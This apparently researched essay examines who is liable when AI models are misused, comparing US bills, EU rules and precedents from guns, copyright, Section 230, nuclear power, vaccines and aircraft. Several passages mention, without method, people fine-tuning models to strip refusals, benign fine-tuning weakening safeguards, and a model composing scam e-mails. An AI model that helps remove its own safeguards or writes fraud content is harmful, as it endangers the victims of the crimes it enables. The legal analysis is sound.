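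Negligence law already applies to careless open release, and Meta, Google and OpenAI have all published weights anyway. This is some evidence that liability wouldn't end open release. It isn't conclusive, because developers may expect victims to have trouble tracing harm to an open model, and a large verdict could change their minds.

More evidence comes from older industries. Ramakrishnan quotes the law professor Nora Freeman Engstrom, who found that after Congress shielded vaccine manufacturers from liability, research flourished, several new vaccines reached the market and prices partly stabilised. This suggests liability had been holding the industry back, but a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes.

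The economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo studied a closer parallel in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022). Around 1990, jaw implants failed in large numbers and their manufacturer went bankrupt, so patients sued the chemical company that had supplied the plastic. Major suppliers then stopped selling to makers of permanent implants, who were a tiny part of their business. Patenting of implants fell by about a third compared with other medical devices, while the suppliers' own patenting hardly changed.

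That is fairly strong evidence that liability can drive away the supplier of a general-purpose material when it earns little from the risky customers. A developer of open models is in a similar position, except that it cannot refuse only the risky customers and has to withhold the model from everyone. But the implants failed without any crime, and a developer sued over a user's crime may find it easier to persuade a court to blame the criminal. The study makes it plausible that liability would also deter AI developers, but it does not show how large the effect would be.

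### Foreign models beyond the reach of American courts

If American developers stop publishing, their users may turn to models from abroad. Alibaba's Qwen family alone accounted for 96 (19.2%) of the 500 models that Chae and colleagues examined. Downloads come from all over the world, so this figure doesn't show how many American companies rely on Qwen. But an American company can get a Chinese model from the repository as easily as a domestic one.

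Foreign models will also become more dangerous. In an April 2026 interview that Ramakrishnan cites, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark predicted that open models from China would match the hacking abilities of the model Anthropic was then restricting within a year and a half.

Chinese developers of open models would be hard to sue in the United States. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a worker injured in New Jersey by a metal-cutting machine could not sue its English manufacturer in the state's courts, because the manufacturer had not done enough to seek business there. A Chinese company that merely uploads weights to a public website could make a similar argument. Even if the company lost the case, the victim might have to ask a Chinese court to enforce the American judgment in order to collect the money.

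An American company that hosts the model is much easier to sue, but the ARCH Act exempts it. If someone used a Chinese model on an American company's servers to cause a catastrophe, victims could sue only the Chinese developer under the act and would need other laws to sue the host. The EU directive handles this better because victims can claim against the importer of a foreign product, or against a company that has built the foreign model into its own product.

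Foreign competition weakens the case for strict rules on American open models, but only for abilities that foreign models already have. If an American developer released a model that was far better at hacking than anything available from China, any criminal or foreign government could immediately use its new abilities. The existence of weaker Chinese models would not excuse the developer from checking the model before releasing it.

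## How liability is divided and shifted between companies

When an American company hosts a model trained by a Chinese company, the Chinese company never sees the American customers. If one of those customers commits a crime with the model, both companies may be partly to blame along with the criminal, and the law has to determine how much each of them pays.

Complaints about "shifting liability" can mean two things. Some people mean that suing developers moves the blame from a wrongdoer to a toolmaker, and they argue for holding the user responsible. Others mean that developers use contracts to move their own liability onto the businesses that build on their models. The Future of Life Institute makes the second complaint in the findings of its ARCH Act, adding that those businesses have limited ability to test the models or make them safe. A person can make both complaints, believing that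 a hacker deserves most of the blame for an attack but objecting when a developer makes a startup pay for the developer's own carelessness.

### Three wrongdoers and one $50 million loss

Suppose the hacker in the retail-chain case breaks in using a subscription tool for testing network security. A smaller company, the deployer, built the tool on the developer's model, and the hacker never deals with the developer. He still has only $20,000. A jury finds him 50% at fault, the developer 30% for leaving out a safeguard, and the deployer 20% for never checking whether its customers own the networks they test.

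Under joint and several liability, the chain can collect the whole $50 million from the developer. The developer can then claim contribution, which is repayment from the others at fault, but it gets almost nothing from the hacker. Under several liability, each party owes only its own share, so the chain bears whatever the hacker can't pay. As a compromise, some states have the solvent parties divide the unpaid share in proportion to their fault.

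| Rule | Developer pays | Deployer pays | Chain's unpaid loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Joint and several, with contribution | $39.98 million | $10 million | none |
| Unpaid share divided between the companies | about $30 million | about $20 million | none |
| Several | $15 million | $10 million | $24.98 million |

Andreessen Horowitz prefers several liability. The best argument for it is that a developer 30% at fault would otherwise pay for 80% of the loss, and a developer 1% at fault could pay for nearly all of it. Plaintiffs would then have a reason to look for a rich defendant who did something slightly wrong. The argument against it is that somebody has to bear the hacker's share, and several liability leaves it with the chain, the only party in the case that did nothing wrong.

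Several liability works especially badly when one of the wrongdoers is a criminal. Jurors who compare a careless company with a hacker may well put 90% of the fault on the hacker. The two companies would then owe $5 million between them, even though the precautions they left out were meant to stop hackers. Under the American Law Institute's restatement on dividing liability, a defendant who failed to protect someone from a specific intentional wrong must pay the wrongdoer's share too. Florida's highest court reached a similar result in *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald* (1997), a suit over a shooting in a Wal-Mart car park, when it refused to let the defendants reduce their share by blaming the gunman. The legislature reversed that rule for property owners in 2023, but the older rule may still matter in the Florida State University cases because an AI developer is not being sued as a property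 owner.

In California, defendants are jointly liable for economic losses, but each pays only its own share of losses such as pain or the loss of a relative's companionship. The chain could therefore collect all its losses from the developer, while a bereaved family could collect only the developer's share for the loss of companionship.

The choice of rule also affects how careful the companies are. Suppose checking who owns each network would cost the deployer $150,000 a year and cut the yearly chance of a $50 million break-in from 1% to 0.2%. The check would reduce expected losses by $400,000 a year. But a deployer that owes only 20% of the loss expects to pay $100,000 a year without the check, so it would save money by skipping it. If the deployer also had to cover part of the hacker's share, it would expect to pay about $200,000 a year without the check, so it would save money by running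 it.

All of this assumes that a jury can work out each company's share. A single product may involve a data supplier, the company that trained the model, another that fine-tuned it and a fourth that sells it. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) suggests borrowing from Superfund, the American law on cleaning up toxic sites, and making each company prove that it should pay less. That would help a victim who can't see how the companies divided the work.

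### What a developer's contract does

The May 2025 version of OpenAI's agreement with business customers makes the customer "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs". Each side also agrees to indemnify the other against some claims. OpenAI covers the customer against claims that OpenAI's services infringe intellectual property. The customer covers OpenAI against outsiders' claims related to the customer's own applications, or to any use of the services that breaks the agreement. OpenAI's *Service Terms* extend the company's indemnity to enterprise customers whose outputs infringe intellectual property, unless the customer disabled safety features or altered the output.

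If the developer in the retail-chain case used these terms, its own promises would not help the deployer, because the chain's complaint isn't about copyright. But the deployer's promise seems to cover the chain's claim, which arose from the deployer's security tool. After paying the chain $50 million, the developer could demand all of it from the deployer, instead of the $10 million it could recover through contribution. The deployer's best defence would be that many American courts apply an indemnity to the protected company's own negligence only if the wording makes that clear. OpenAI's clause doesn't mention negligence by OpenAI.

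The agreement also caps each side's liability to the other at the fees the deployer paid in the previous twelve months, but the cap doesn't apply to indemnities. If the developer broke the agreement, a deployer that had paid $300,000 in that period could recover at most $300,000, unless the developer had been grossly negligent or worse. The deployer's own promise to indemnify the developer has no cap.

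None of this reduces what the retail chain can claim, since the chain didn't sign the contract. The contract only affects which company finally bears the loss, and it may not change even that if the deployer is small. If the deployer is worth $5 million, the $10 million it owes for its own carelessness would bankrupt it anyway. The indemnity matters more when the deployer is a bank or hospital group that can pay, or when it wasn't careless. The complaint about contracts is strongest in this last case, because a blameless deployer owes no contribution, but OpenAI's clause applies whether or not the customer was at fault.

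Developers can reply that a contract may put a risk on the company best able to control it, and that only the deployer could have checked its customers in this case. Williams and colleagues note that an indemnity clause can favour either party. The health law scholar Michelle Mello told Stanford HAI that hospitals are in "a great position to bargain" and should use their contracts to make developers carry a fair share of liability. A startup that accepts standard terms by clicking "I agree" has much less leverage.

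### Bans on waivers and indemnities

The AI LEAD Act, the U.S. Senate bill on product liability, would restrict these contracts by barring developers from using terms that waive a deployer's rights, rule out a court or procedure, or unreasonably limit liability for harm from the product. OpenAI's requirement that customers arbitrate disputes and its twelve-month limit would be obvious targets. The Trump America AI Act, the Senate discussion draft from March 2026, contains a similar ban, according to Barnes & Thornburg.

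The AI LEAD Act does not mention a deployer's promise to indemnify a developer. The developer could argue that such a promise does not limit anyone's liability, because the victim can still collect in full and the promise only changes which company pays in the end. If courts agreed, the Act's ban on terms that limit liability would not cover indemnity clauses, which deployers have most reason to fear.

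The ARCH Act voids any promise by someone other than a frontier developer to indemnify a frontier developer for liability under the act. Frontier developers can still indemnify each other. The wording may be too broad, because an insurer is also someone other than a frontier developer who promises to indemnify one. A court that applied the wording literally would void the developer's liability insurance. The drafters presumably didn't intend this, since insurance is one of the few ways to make sure that victims of a catastrophe get paid.

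Deployers would still bear some of the cost under a ban, because developers would raise their prices or refuse customers whose business looked risky. Even so, a deployer is better off paying a known price every month than owing an unlimited sum after a crime it may have been unable to prevent.

### Whether to exempt deployers

Under the AI LEAD Act, a deployer is liable as a developer would be only if it substantially modifies the system or intentionally misuses it. The security company did neither. If the chain could sue under the bill, which is doubtful because the chain is a company, the court would have to dismiss the security company on request, provided a developer able to pay was already in the case. The hacker would also count as a deployer, because the bill's definition includes anyone who uses the system for personal purposes.

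If the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer owes whatever the developer would have owed. The deployer can then try to recover that money and its legal fees from the developer. This gives people harmed by a Chinese model an American company to sue, which the ARCH Act does not. Foreign developers would also have to appoint an agent in the United States to receive lawsuits before offering their systems there.

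The bill is much less clear about cases where both companies are liable. Each may be "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm" that its own conduct caused. The phrase is contradictory because joint and several liability means owing the whole amount, not a portion. A court could interpret it either way, and in a case like the retail chain's, the difference would be about $25 million.

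The ARCH Act makes all the frontier developers that contributed to a model jointly and severally liable, and lets them recover from each other according to how much each contributed to the harm. It exempts deployers, resellers, cloud providers and companies that build the model into their own products. A company under common control with the developer gets no exemption, so a developer could not avoid liability by moving its riskiest business into a subsidiary.

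Under the institute's other model bill, on product liability, developers, distributors and deployers could instead all be jointly and severally liable, according to the Future of Life Institute's two-page summary, *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026). The summary also says that liability would fall only on frontier developers and not on startups, and the two statements are hard to reconcile.

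The main objection to exempting deployers from liability is that it removes the pressure on the companies that know the setting best. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) observes that the people and firms using a system best understand what could go wrong in their own work, though they may not know about weaknesses others discovered earlier in the supply chain. For example, the developer of a general-purpose model can't tell whether a user owns the network he wants to test, but the company selling him the testing tool can ask for proof.

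Under the ARCH Act, victims could still sue a careless deployer for negligence. The deployer would escape paying only for a catastrophe that it took reasonable care to avoid. The AI LEAD Act probably allows the same suit, because it overrides state law only where the two conflict. But a deployer would argue that a negligence suit in state court conflicts with a federal rule that dismisses the deployer. A sentence in the Act preserving negligence claims against deployers would settle this.

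A developer that pays for the whole loss also has a reason to supervise its customers. It could require every company selling a security tool to check who owns the networks, and cut off those that don't. But supervision becomes harder as the number of customers grows. Microsoft's service for building on OpenAI's models grew from more than 1,000 organisations in early 2023 to more than 18,000 by the end of the year, according to Williams and colleagues.

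Some deployers deserve protection from strict rules. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a hobbyist who puts a free model in an app. If product liability covered free releases, it would ordinarily reach everyone who passed the defective product on, including the hobbyist. Courts justify that rule partly because a seller can press the manufacturer to make a safer product and can spread the cost of injuries over its customers, but a hobbyist can do neither. Ramakrishnan would also treat other participants, such as data suppliers and cloud companies, more leniently, and might make many of them liable only for gross negligence or recklessness. He suggests that non-profit safety testers should perhaps have complete immunity.

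### When a change relieves the original developer

In Ramakrishnan's example, a university carelessly fine-tunes a diagnostic model. This relieves the original developer of liability because the developer had no reason to expect carelessness. If the developer had known that the university's last two medical models had failed in the same way, a court might hold it liable too.

Deliberate removal of safeguards is a harder case because it is so predictable. Ramakrishnan is unsure whether a victim should be able to sue the original developer after someone removes an open model's safeguards and reposts it, since such lawsuits could make open release too expensive.

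The Future of Life Institute's product liability bill would treat the developer as the manufacturer unless a third party "substantially and unforeseeably alters" the model. The AI LEAD Act also relies on foreseeability, defining a substantial modification as a deliberate change that the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated, and that alters the system's purpose, function, design or intended use. A change that only reduces risk doesn't count. A substantial modification protects the developer only from the Act's strict liability claim, and only if it was the sole cause of the harm.

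This definition has the odd effect of protecting a company more when its removal of a safeguard was easier to predict. Suppose the security company had fine-tuned the model to stop refusing requests to attack networks. Developers can easily anticipate that, so it might not count as a substantial modification. The developer would then rightly remain liable. But the security company could ask for dismissal, and it would not be liable as a developer unless a court found that it had intentionally misused the model.

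The foreseeability of a modification is a good reason to keep the original developer in the case, but it shouldn't excuse whoever made the modification. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* proposes a better rule for hosted models, under which removing safeguards would reduce the developer's liability and increase the deployer's or user's. The developer should still bear some liability, because it can monitor customers' fine-tuning on its servers. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) would assign liability for each part of a system to whoever controls that part, and would not let a developer avoid it merely by recording another company as the system's owner.

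European law already holds some companies that modify a product responsible as if they had built it. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) explains that under the EU's AI Act, a deployer that substantially modifies a system or changes its purpose can become its provider and take on a provider's legal duties. The Product Liability Directive similarly treats a company as the manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then supplies it to others.

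A company that modifies a model can weaken its safeguards without knowing it. Williams and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data had this effect. A startup that trains a model on its customer e-mails could therefore end up selling one that helps hackers. The developer is better placed to know about this danger and warn of it, while the startup can repeat the safety tests after its change. If the developer gives no warning and the startup doesn't repeat the tests, a jury could reasonably find both careless.

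### Direct duties for companies that modify models

Lawmakers could also regulate downstream developers before anyone is harmed. The case for doing so is that modifying a model costs little and can have large effects. In research that Williams and colleagues describe, fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, and most of the techniques studied for improving a finished model raised its test scores by more than using five times as much computation in training would have. Rules that bind only the original developer can fail if another company can undo its precautions so easily.

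The case against regulating those who modify models is that there are too many of them to supervise and that startups would find the rules expensive. The repository Hugging Face reportedly held over 900,000 models when Williams and colleagues wrote, many of them apparently altered versions of others. But if the original developer carried every duty, it might forbid modifications altogether or keep its customers under heavy surveillance.

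Williams and colleagues would begin with voluntary guidance for everyone and binding duties for original developers, who would have to consider how others might change their models. If modified models still caused enough harm, regulators could add duties for a small group of downstream developers. These duties would apply only if the law already regulated the original model and the downstream developer had knowingly made a significant change to its safeguards, or had some other reason to think the change could create an unacceptable risk. Such reasons would include an explicit warning from the original developer or a large gain in the model's ability at dangerous tasks. These downstream developers would have to register and show that their versions were acceptably safe.

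The university would probably have no such duties, since it didn't knowingly change the safeguards. Its patients could still sue it for negligence. A security company that deliberately removed the model's refusals would have to register.

The same test could help a jury divide the blame. If the security company had knowingly removed the refusals, jurors might reasonably assign it 30% of the fault and the developer 20%. Under joint and several liability, the retail chain could still collect its $50 million from the developer. The developer could then recover $15 million from the security company instead of $10 million.

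## What the law asks of makers of other technologies

American courts and legislatures have decided who pays when people misuse guns, video recorders, websites and fertiliser. Congress has also written special rules for nuclear power, vaccines and small aircraft, where most harm comes from accidents. Both sides of the AI dispute cite these precedents. How well each one applies to AI depends mainly on what the maker can see and control after the sale, and whether a government agency had to approve the product beforehand.

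### Guns

In 1998 New Orleans and Chicago sued gun manufacturers over the cost of gun violence, and other cities soon did the same. Congress responded with the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005. The act, codified in Title 15 of the U.S. Code, bars civil suits against gun manufacturers and sellers for harm resulting from "the criminal or unlawful misuse" of a gun. Congress wanted to keep guns available for lawful purposes, and it objected to people using the courts to bypass legislatures.

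The act has six exceptions. Victims can sue someone convicted of supplying a gun for a crime, buyers can sue for breach of contract or warranty, and the US attorney general can enforce federal gun laws. The other three exceptions matter more for a comparison with AI:

- Victims can sue a seller for negligent entrustment, which means supplying a gun to someone the seller knows, or should know, is likely to use it dangerously.
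- They can sue a manufacturer or seller that knowingly broke a law on selling or marketing guns, if the violation was a proximate cause of the harm.
- They can sue over a defect in the gun, but if someone fired it in a deliberate criminal act, that act counts as the "sole proximate cause".

A similar law for AI would defeat most of the retail chain's case. The chain could not argue that the model lacked a safeguard, because the subscriber's crime would count as the only cause of the loss. A developer that hosts its model supplies it directly to the user, so the chain might still allege negligent entrustment if the developer had ignored warnings about the subscriber. But the gun law's definition of entrustment requires a risk of physical injury, so Congress would have to reword it to cover a break-in.

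Everytown Law's *PLCAA Manual* (2026), written by gun-control litigators, accepts that the act ended some meritorious cases but denies that it gives absolute immunity. In 2019, for example, Connecticut's highest court let families of the Sandy Hook school shooting victims sue Remington over how it had marketed the rifle. Remington's insurers settled for $73 million in 2022. A discussion draft from Senator Curtis's office (2026) would extend the act's protection to altered guns and to claims under "any theory of liability". Similar wording in an AI statute would protect the publisher of an open-weight model even after someone had removed the model's refusals.

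Mexico tried to use the exception for knowing violations when it sued seven American manufacturers, alleging that they aided and abetted dealers who illegally sold guns to traffickers for the drug cartels. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected the suit in June 2025. In the opinion, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025) reproduces at length, Justice Elena Kagan had little doubt that such sales took place and that the manufacturers knew about them. But the manufacturers sold to independent distributors, who supplied the dealers, and Mexico had not named the rogue dealers or shown that they received special treatment.

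Kagan contrasted this with *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), a criminal case in which a mail-order pharmacy sold a small-town doctor at least 300 times as much morphine as an average doctor needed. The pharmacy gave him discounts on his largest orders and used high-pressure sales methods, although federal officials had warned it that lawbreaking doctors were buying from it. An AI developer would be doing the equivalent if it recognised that a customer was a hacker and offered him a discount for using the model more.

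The law firm Weil (2025) thinks the Mexico ruling matters to any company sued over its customers' misuse. It does matter to claims like Florida's allegation that OpenAI "aided and abetted" mass shooters, but it has much less bearing on negligence claims. Mexico had to show that the manufacturers meant the illegal sales to succeed, because the 2005 act had ruled out an ordinary negligence claim, and Congress has passed no such act for AI.

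The comparison with guns is also weak on the facts when the developer hosts its model, because the developer receives users' requests, while a gun manufacturer has no contact with the person who fires the gun. The publisher of an open-weight model is in much the same position as the gun manufacturer, except that it has no distributors to supervise.

### Video recorders, file sharing and internet access

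In *Sony v. Universal City Studios* (1984), film studios argued that Sony was liable because people used its Betamax video recorder to copy television programmes illegally. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Sony because the recorder was "capable of substantial noninfringing uses", such as recording a programme to watch later. By the end of the decade, studios were earning more from video cassettes than from cinemas. That they later profited so much from the technology they had tried to suppress supports Andrew Ng's argument about motors better than his own example does.

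The defendants in *MGM v. Grokster* (2005) distributed file-sharing software, which people mostly used to copy music and films. The court held that they could be liable for inducing infringement, even though the software was general-purpose, because they had promoted it to users of Napster, an earlier infringing service. They had also declined to filter out illegal files, though the court said that failing to filter would not be enough by itself to make them liable. Grokster shut down its service within months.

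In March 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court limited this kind of liability further in *Cox Communications, Inc., et al. v. Sony Music Entertainment et al* (2026). Cox provides internet access to about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, music companies sent it 163,148 notices of suspected infringement. Cox cut off 32 subscribers for infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills, though Cox said its warnings and suspensions had stopped 98% of the infringement it identified. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion.

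The U.S. Supreme Court overturned the verdict. It held that a service provider is liable for its users' copyright infringement only if it intended them to infringe, which a plaintiff can prove by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or tailored the service to it. Knowing about the infringement and doing too little to stop it is not enough. In a negligence case, the 32 disconnections would have been strong evidence for the music companies.

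The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) expects the ruling to make it harder to hold AI companies liable when users infringe copyright with their tools. Broadband Breakfast's *Supreme Court's Cox Ruling Reshapes Copyright Fight* (2026) describes it as a ready-made defence for developers. But the ruling interprets copyright law, and a court hearing the retail chain's negligence claim would not need to find intent on the developer's part.

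Developers can still cite the ruling as a model for tort law. Lyons (2026), in *Sony Loss Strengthens Sony Standard in Cox ISP Copyright Decision*, praises it for putting liability on the people most responsible for the harm. The court ruled for Cox even though it accepted that suing individual infringers does little to stop infringement online. So the retail chain cannot win merely by pointing out that the subscriber has no money.

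Cox is a poor comparison for an AI developer mainly because the two companies know different things about what their users do. Cox could link an internet address to an account, but it couldn't tell which customer in a coffee shop had downloaded a song, or control what anyone did online. A developer that hosts its model has access to the conversation and can refuse a single request without closing the account.

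Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority's rule too narrow. Under that rule, she wrote, a provider could safely sell a connection to a customer who said another company had cut him off for years of piracy. She would have let courts infer intent when a company was practically certain that its help would lead to a wrong. Her example was someone who hands over a gun knowing that the recipient will shoot somebody. A developer's staff will rarely be that certain about a user, but they might be if the user had told the model exactly what he planned to do.

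Her opinion also contains a warning for anyone who wants a safe harbour for AI developers. Since 1998 federal law has protected internet providers from some copyright claims if they have a reasonable policy of cutting off repeat infringers. Now that a provider like Cox isn't liable even without such a policy, it has little legal reason to keep one. Dean Ball's certifiers would face the same problem if courts decided that developers were almost never liable for misuse, because few developers would then submit to a yearly audit in return for immunity.

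### Websites that host other people's words

Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996, gives websites their broadest legal protection. In 1995, a New York court had ruled that Prodigy, an online service, could be liable for a user's defamatory post, partly because it moderated its message boards. Companies could therefore have reduced their legal risk by not moderating at all. Section 230 removed that incentive by forbidding courts to treat a website as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. This made it practical to host millions of posts without checking each one, but it also left many people harmed by those posts with no one to sue except an anonymous user.

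Section 230 does not protect a company from liability for words it helped to create, and a chatbot composes its answers. Even Reason, which opposes the AI LEAD Act, describes the chatbot as the speaker. Brown's *Does Section 230 Protect AI* reports that former Representative Chris Cox, who co-wrote the statute, agrees that it doesn't cover what an AI generates.

Two rulings from March 2026 suggest that Section 230 may protect a company when it spreads scammers' advertisements, but not when its AI tool writes the false statements in them. In *Bouck v. Meta*, investors lost money after seeing fraudulent Facebook advertisements for a Chinese penny stock, and alleged that Meta's generative AI tool had written some of the false statements. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, reports that Judge Richard Seeborg refused to apply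 Section 230 because the wording was Meta's, even if the scammers had inspired it. On the same day, in *Suddeth v. Meta*, he applied it to a claim that Meta's algorithms had spread scammers' advertisements.

The lawyers Baran, Kim and Halberstadter disagree with the *Bouck* ruling. They argue that a generative tool is neutral because it works the same way for every user, and that its output depends on what the user types. This is convincing when a scammer writes the lie and the model corrects his grammar, but less so when he asks for an e-mail that appears to come from a bank and the model invents an urgent problem with the victim's account. The developer didn't choose that lie, but its model wrote it, so the developer did more than host it.

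Meta also argued that no employee had looked at the advertisements, because software reviewed them. Seeborg replied that Meta had chosen to use the software and could not rely on it to claim ignorance. Goldman thinks Seeborg was too quick to answer a difficult question about when a machine "knows" something. If other courts accept the reasoning, a developer will find it harder to dismiss an automated flag that nobody read. The investors lost in June because of the argument that had got them past Section 230. They had argued that Meta helped to write the advertisements, which meant they were suing over Meta's own false statements about shares they had bought. A federal securities statute barred them from doing that under state law.

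Some companies already face suits over statements that plainly came from their models. In July 2026 Google failed to end a defamation suit by the activist Robby Starbuck over its AI's statements, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). In the German case about Google's search summaries, the AI confused two publishers with other companies and linked them to scams, according to Techdirt's *Liability stories*. No user had provided those accusations, so Google could hardly claim that it was only hosting them.

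Congress has not settled whether Section 230 protects AI companies. Fortune (2025) reports that Senator Ted Cruz blocked a bill that would have denied them this immunity, and quotes a lawyer who expects courts to apply Section 230 as broadly as they can. In August 2026 a federal appeals court held that Section 230 is a defence against liability rather than an immunity from being sued, according to Techdirt's *Section 230 stories*, so even companies that Section 230 protects could spend more on legal fees before they win.

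Section 230 would matter in the retail chain's case only if its claim depended on the model's words. A lawsuit over an agent breaking into a network is not about publication.

### Snapchat's speed filter and *Twitter v. Taamneh*

Section 230 also allows some claims about a website's own design. Snapchat had a filter that showed how fast a user was moving, and some young people believed the app would reward them for going over 100 miles an hour. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the parents of two boys who died in a high-speed crash sued over the filter. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 did not block the claim, because the parents were suing Snap as a designer, not a publisher. The court only allowed the case to proceed and did not find Snap liable, contrary to what Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional.

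*Maynard v. Snapchat* (2022), a less famous case about the same filter, is closer to the retail chain's situation. A driver who was allegedly using the filter at more than 100 miles an hour hit another car and badly injured a man inside it. The injured man was a stranger to Snap, as the chain is to the developer. Georgia's highest court held that a manufacturer's duty to design a reasonably safe product can extend to foreseeable misuse by a third party. The injured man still had to prove that the design was unreasonable and had caused the crash. The filter arguably encouraged the misuse, so the precedent applies more strongly to models that encourage users to do harm than to models that merely fail to stop them.

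*Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) is the leading precedent for companies. Relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack accused social media companies of helping the group by hosting its propaganda and recruitment. The U.S. Supreme Court dismissed the case because the companies had treated the group like their billion other users and had at most "stood back and watched". The companies had not encouraged or advised the attackers.

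A chatbot does give advice, which is the most important difference for the Florida State University cases. If a user asks how to load a shotgun and the model explains, the developer's product has actively helped the user. That helps a victim argue in a negligence case that the company's own conduct added to the danger, though it doesn't make the developer an accomplice, since nobody at the company intended a shooting.

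### Nuclear power

A private nuclear industry would not have developed without the Price-Anderson Act, parts of which Henson would copy for AI. In the 1950s insurers would cover only $60 million per reactor, and companies told Congress that they would withdraw unless it limited their liability. The 1957 act provided up to $500 million more in government money and capped total liability at $560 million.

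The industry now pays for almost all of its own cover, through the two layers that Henson would copy. The first is generally $500 million of insurance for each large reactor site. In the second, all the country's operators owe up to about $158 million for each of their reactors, in instalments of no more than about $25 million per reactor a year. With some 95 reactors and a small surcharge for legal costs, the two layers come to roughly $16 billion. Liability is capped at that amount, though Congress has promised to consider further help for victims. In 2024 Congress extended the act to 2065.

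The act also channels liability, directing all claims to one source of money. Victims can sue the company that designed the reactor, but the operators' cover pays. For the most serious accidents, operators give up certain defences, including blaming a third person's unforeseeable act. Victims of sabotage could therefore be paid without anyone first settling whether the operator should have prevented it.

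Supporters of developer liability can fairly cite that last rule, since it overrides the defence an AI developer would most like to use. But their comparison is weakened by the way Price-Anderson channels liability to the operator and protects the designer, while the ARCH Act makes the designer liable and exempts most operators. This difference disappears when a developer hosts its own model, because the developer is then also the operator, but it remains for open-weight models, where the operator may be the hacker himself.

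No accident has been large enough to test the scheme. Three Mile Island in 1979 cost insurers about $71 million in claims and legal expenses, and operators have never had to contribute to the second layer. Economists disagree about what the cap is worth. In 1990 Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated it at about $22 million a year for each reactor under the rules Congress had adopted in 1988, while the Congressional Budget Office in 2008 put it at about $600,000. If experts disagree this much about reactors, whose designs regulators have studied for decades, any figure for a cap on liability for AI catastrophes would be largely a guess.

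### Vaccines

In the late 1970s and 1980s, parents sued manufacturers of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, which they believed had caused brain damage in their children. The number of suits rose from nine between 1978 and 1981 to more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011). Two of the three American manufacturers withdrew from the market. The third, Lederle, estimated that its potential liability was 200 times its annual sales, and its production problems in 1984 led to shortages.

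In 1986 Congress set up a compensation programme for vaccine injuries. Before suing, a family must claim from a public fund, financed by a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. The family doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. If the child suffers a listed injury within a set time after the vaccination, officials presume that the vaccine caused it. The programme pays medical costs and lost earnings, and up to $250,000 each for pain and for a death. It has paid out more than $5 billion. Families can refuse an award and sue the manufacturer, but the Supreme Court held in *Bruesewitz* that they cannot sue on the ground that the vaccine should have had a safer design.

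a16z suggests capping damages in AI cases along the lines of this programme. Its account leaves out the fund, which is the reason the cap is tolerable. Injured children get less than a jury might have awarded, but they get it without proving fault. A cap copied without the fund would only reduce what the retail chain could win.

The economic reason for the vaccine-injury compensation programme applies to some AI models. A vaccinated child protects classmates who pay the manufacturer nothing, much as a model that finds a software flaw protects people who never use the model. But vaccine injuries are rare side effects of proper use, and doctors know roughly which injuries to look for. Officials running an AI fund would have to decide whether a model had contributed to a particular fraud or break-in, and criminals might stage fake ones.

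Raising the money would be easier. If developers paid one cent for every hundred requests, 500 billion requests would raise $50 million, enough to compensate the retail chain once. But careless and careful developers would pay the same rate, so the levy would give neither a reason to add a safeguard. Vaccine manufacturers need that incentive less, because federal regulators must approve a vaccine before anyone can sell it.

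### Small aircraft

American manufacturers shipped 17,811 small aircraft in 1978 and only 928 in 1994. They blamed lawsuits, which could involve planes that were decades old and had passed through many owners and mechanics. The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 barred most claims over aircraft with fewer than 20 seats once the aircraft were 18 years old. Replacing a part starts a new 18-year period for that part.

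Cessna, which had stopped making small piston-engined planes in 1986, started again after the act passed. Shipments rose to 2,816 in 2000. The act probably helped, since Cessna had promised to resume production if Congress passed it. But shipments stayed far below the 1978 level even after six years of protection, which suggests lawsuits were only part of the problem. Fuel had become more expensive, a tax break for buyers had ended, and many used planes were for sale.

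*Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012), by the economists Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok, uses the 18-year limit to compare aircraft accidents before and after the manufacturer's liability ended. Once owners and pilots could no longer sue, they were less likely to have accidents and showed signs of taking more care. The study is good evidence that users can be more careful when nobody else will pay for an accident. But the pilots were protecting their own lives, whereas the hacker in the retail-chain case doesn't share the chain's loss. The study also provides little evidence about how manufacturers design new planes, for which they remain liable.

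a16z cites the act as a model for a time limit on AI claims. Yet the act does not stop claims by people who were not aboard the aircraft. If an old plane crashes into a house, the family inside can still sue the manufacturer, subject to ordinary state law. The retail chain is in the position of that family. A faithful copy of the aircraft act would limit claims by the developer's customers and preserve the chain's. It would also preserve claims where the manufacturer had knowingly misled the regulator about a danger.

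The length of the limit also matters. A plane may fly for forty years, and an 18-year limit gives its defects time to appear. Developers replace their leading models within months, but people can keep running downloaded weights indefinitely. A limit of two or three years might cover most of a hosted model's useful life but cut off claims over the same developer's open models that people still use.

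### Fertiliser and other chemicals

The court cases that most resemble the misuse of an open model are about fertiliser. In 1995 a bomb made with ammonium nitrate fertiliser destroyed a federal building in Oklahoma City and killed 168 people. Victims sued a manufacturer, arguing that it could have added chemicals to make the fertiliser harder to detonate. A federal appeals court rejected the suit in *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), holding that the bombing was unforeseeable and broke the chain of causation. Another court reached a similar result the next year in a case about the 1993 World Trade Center bombing.

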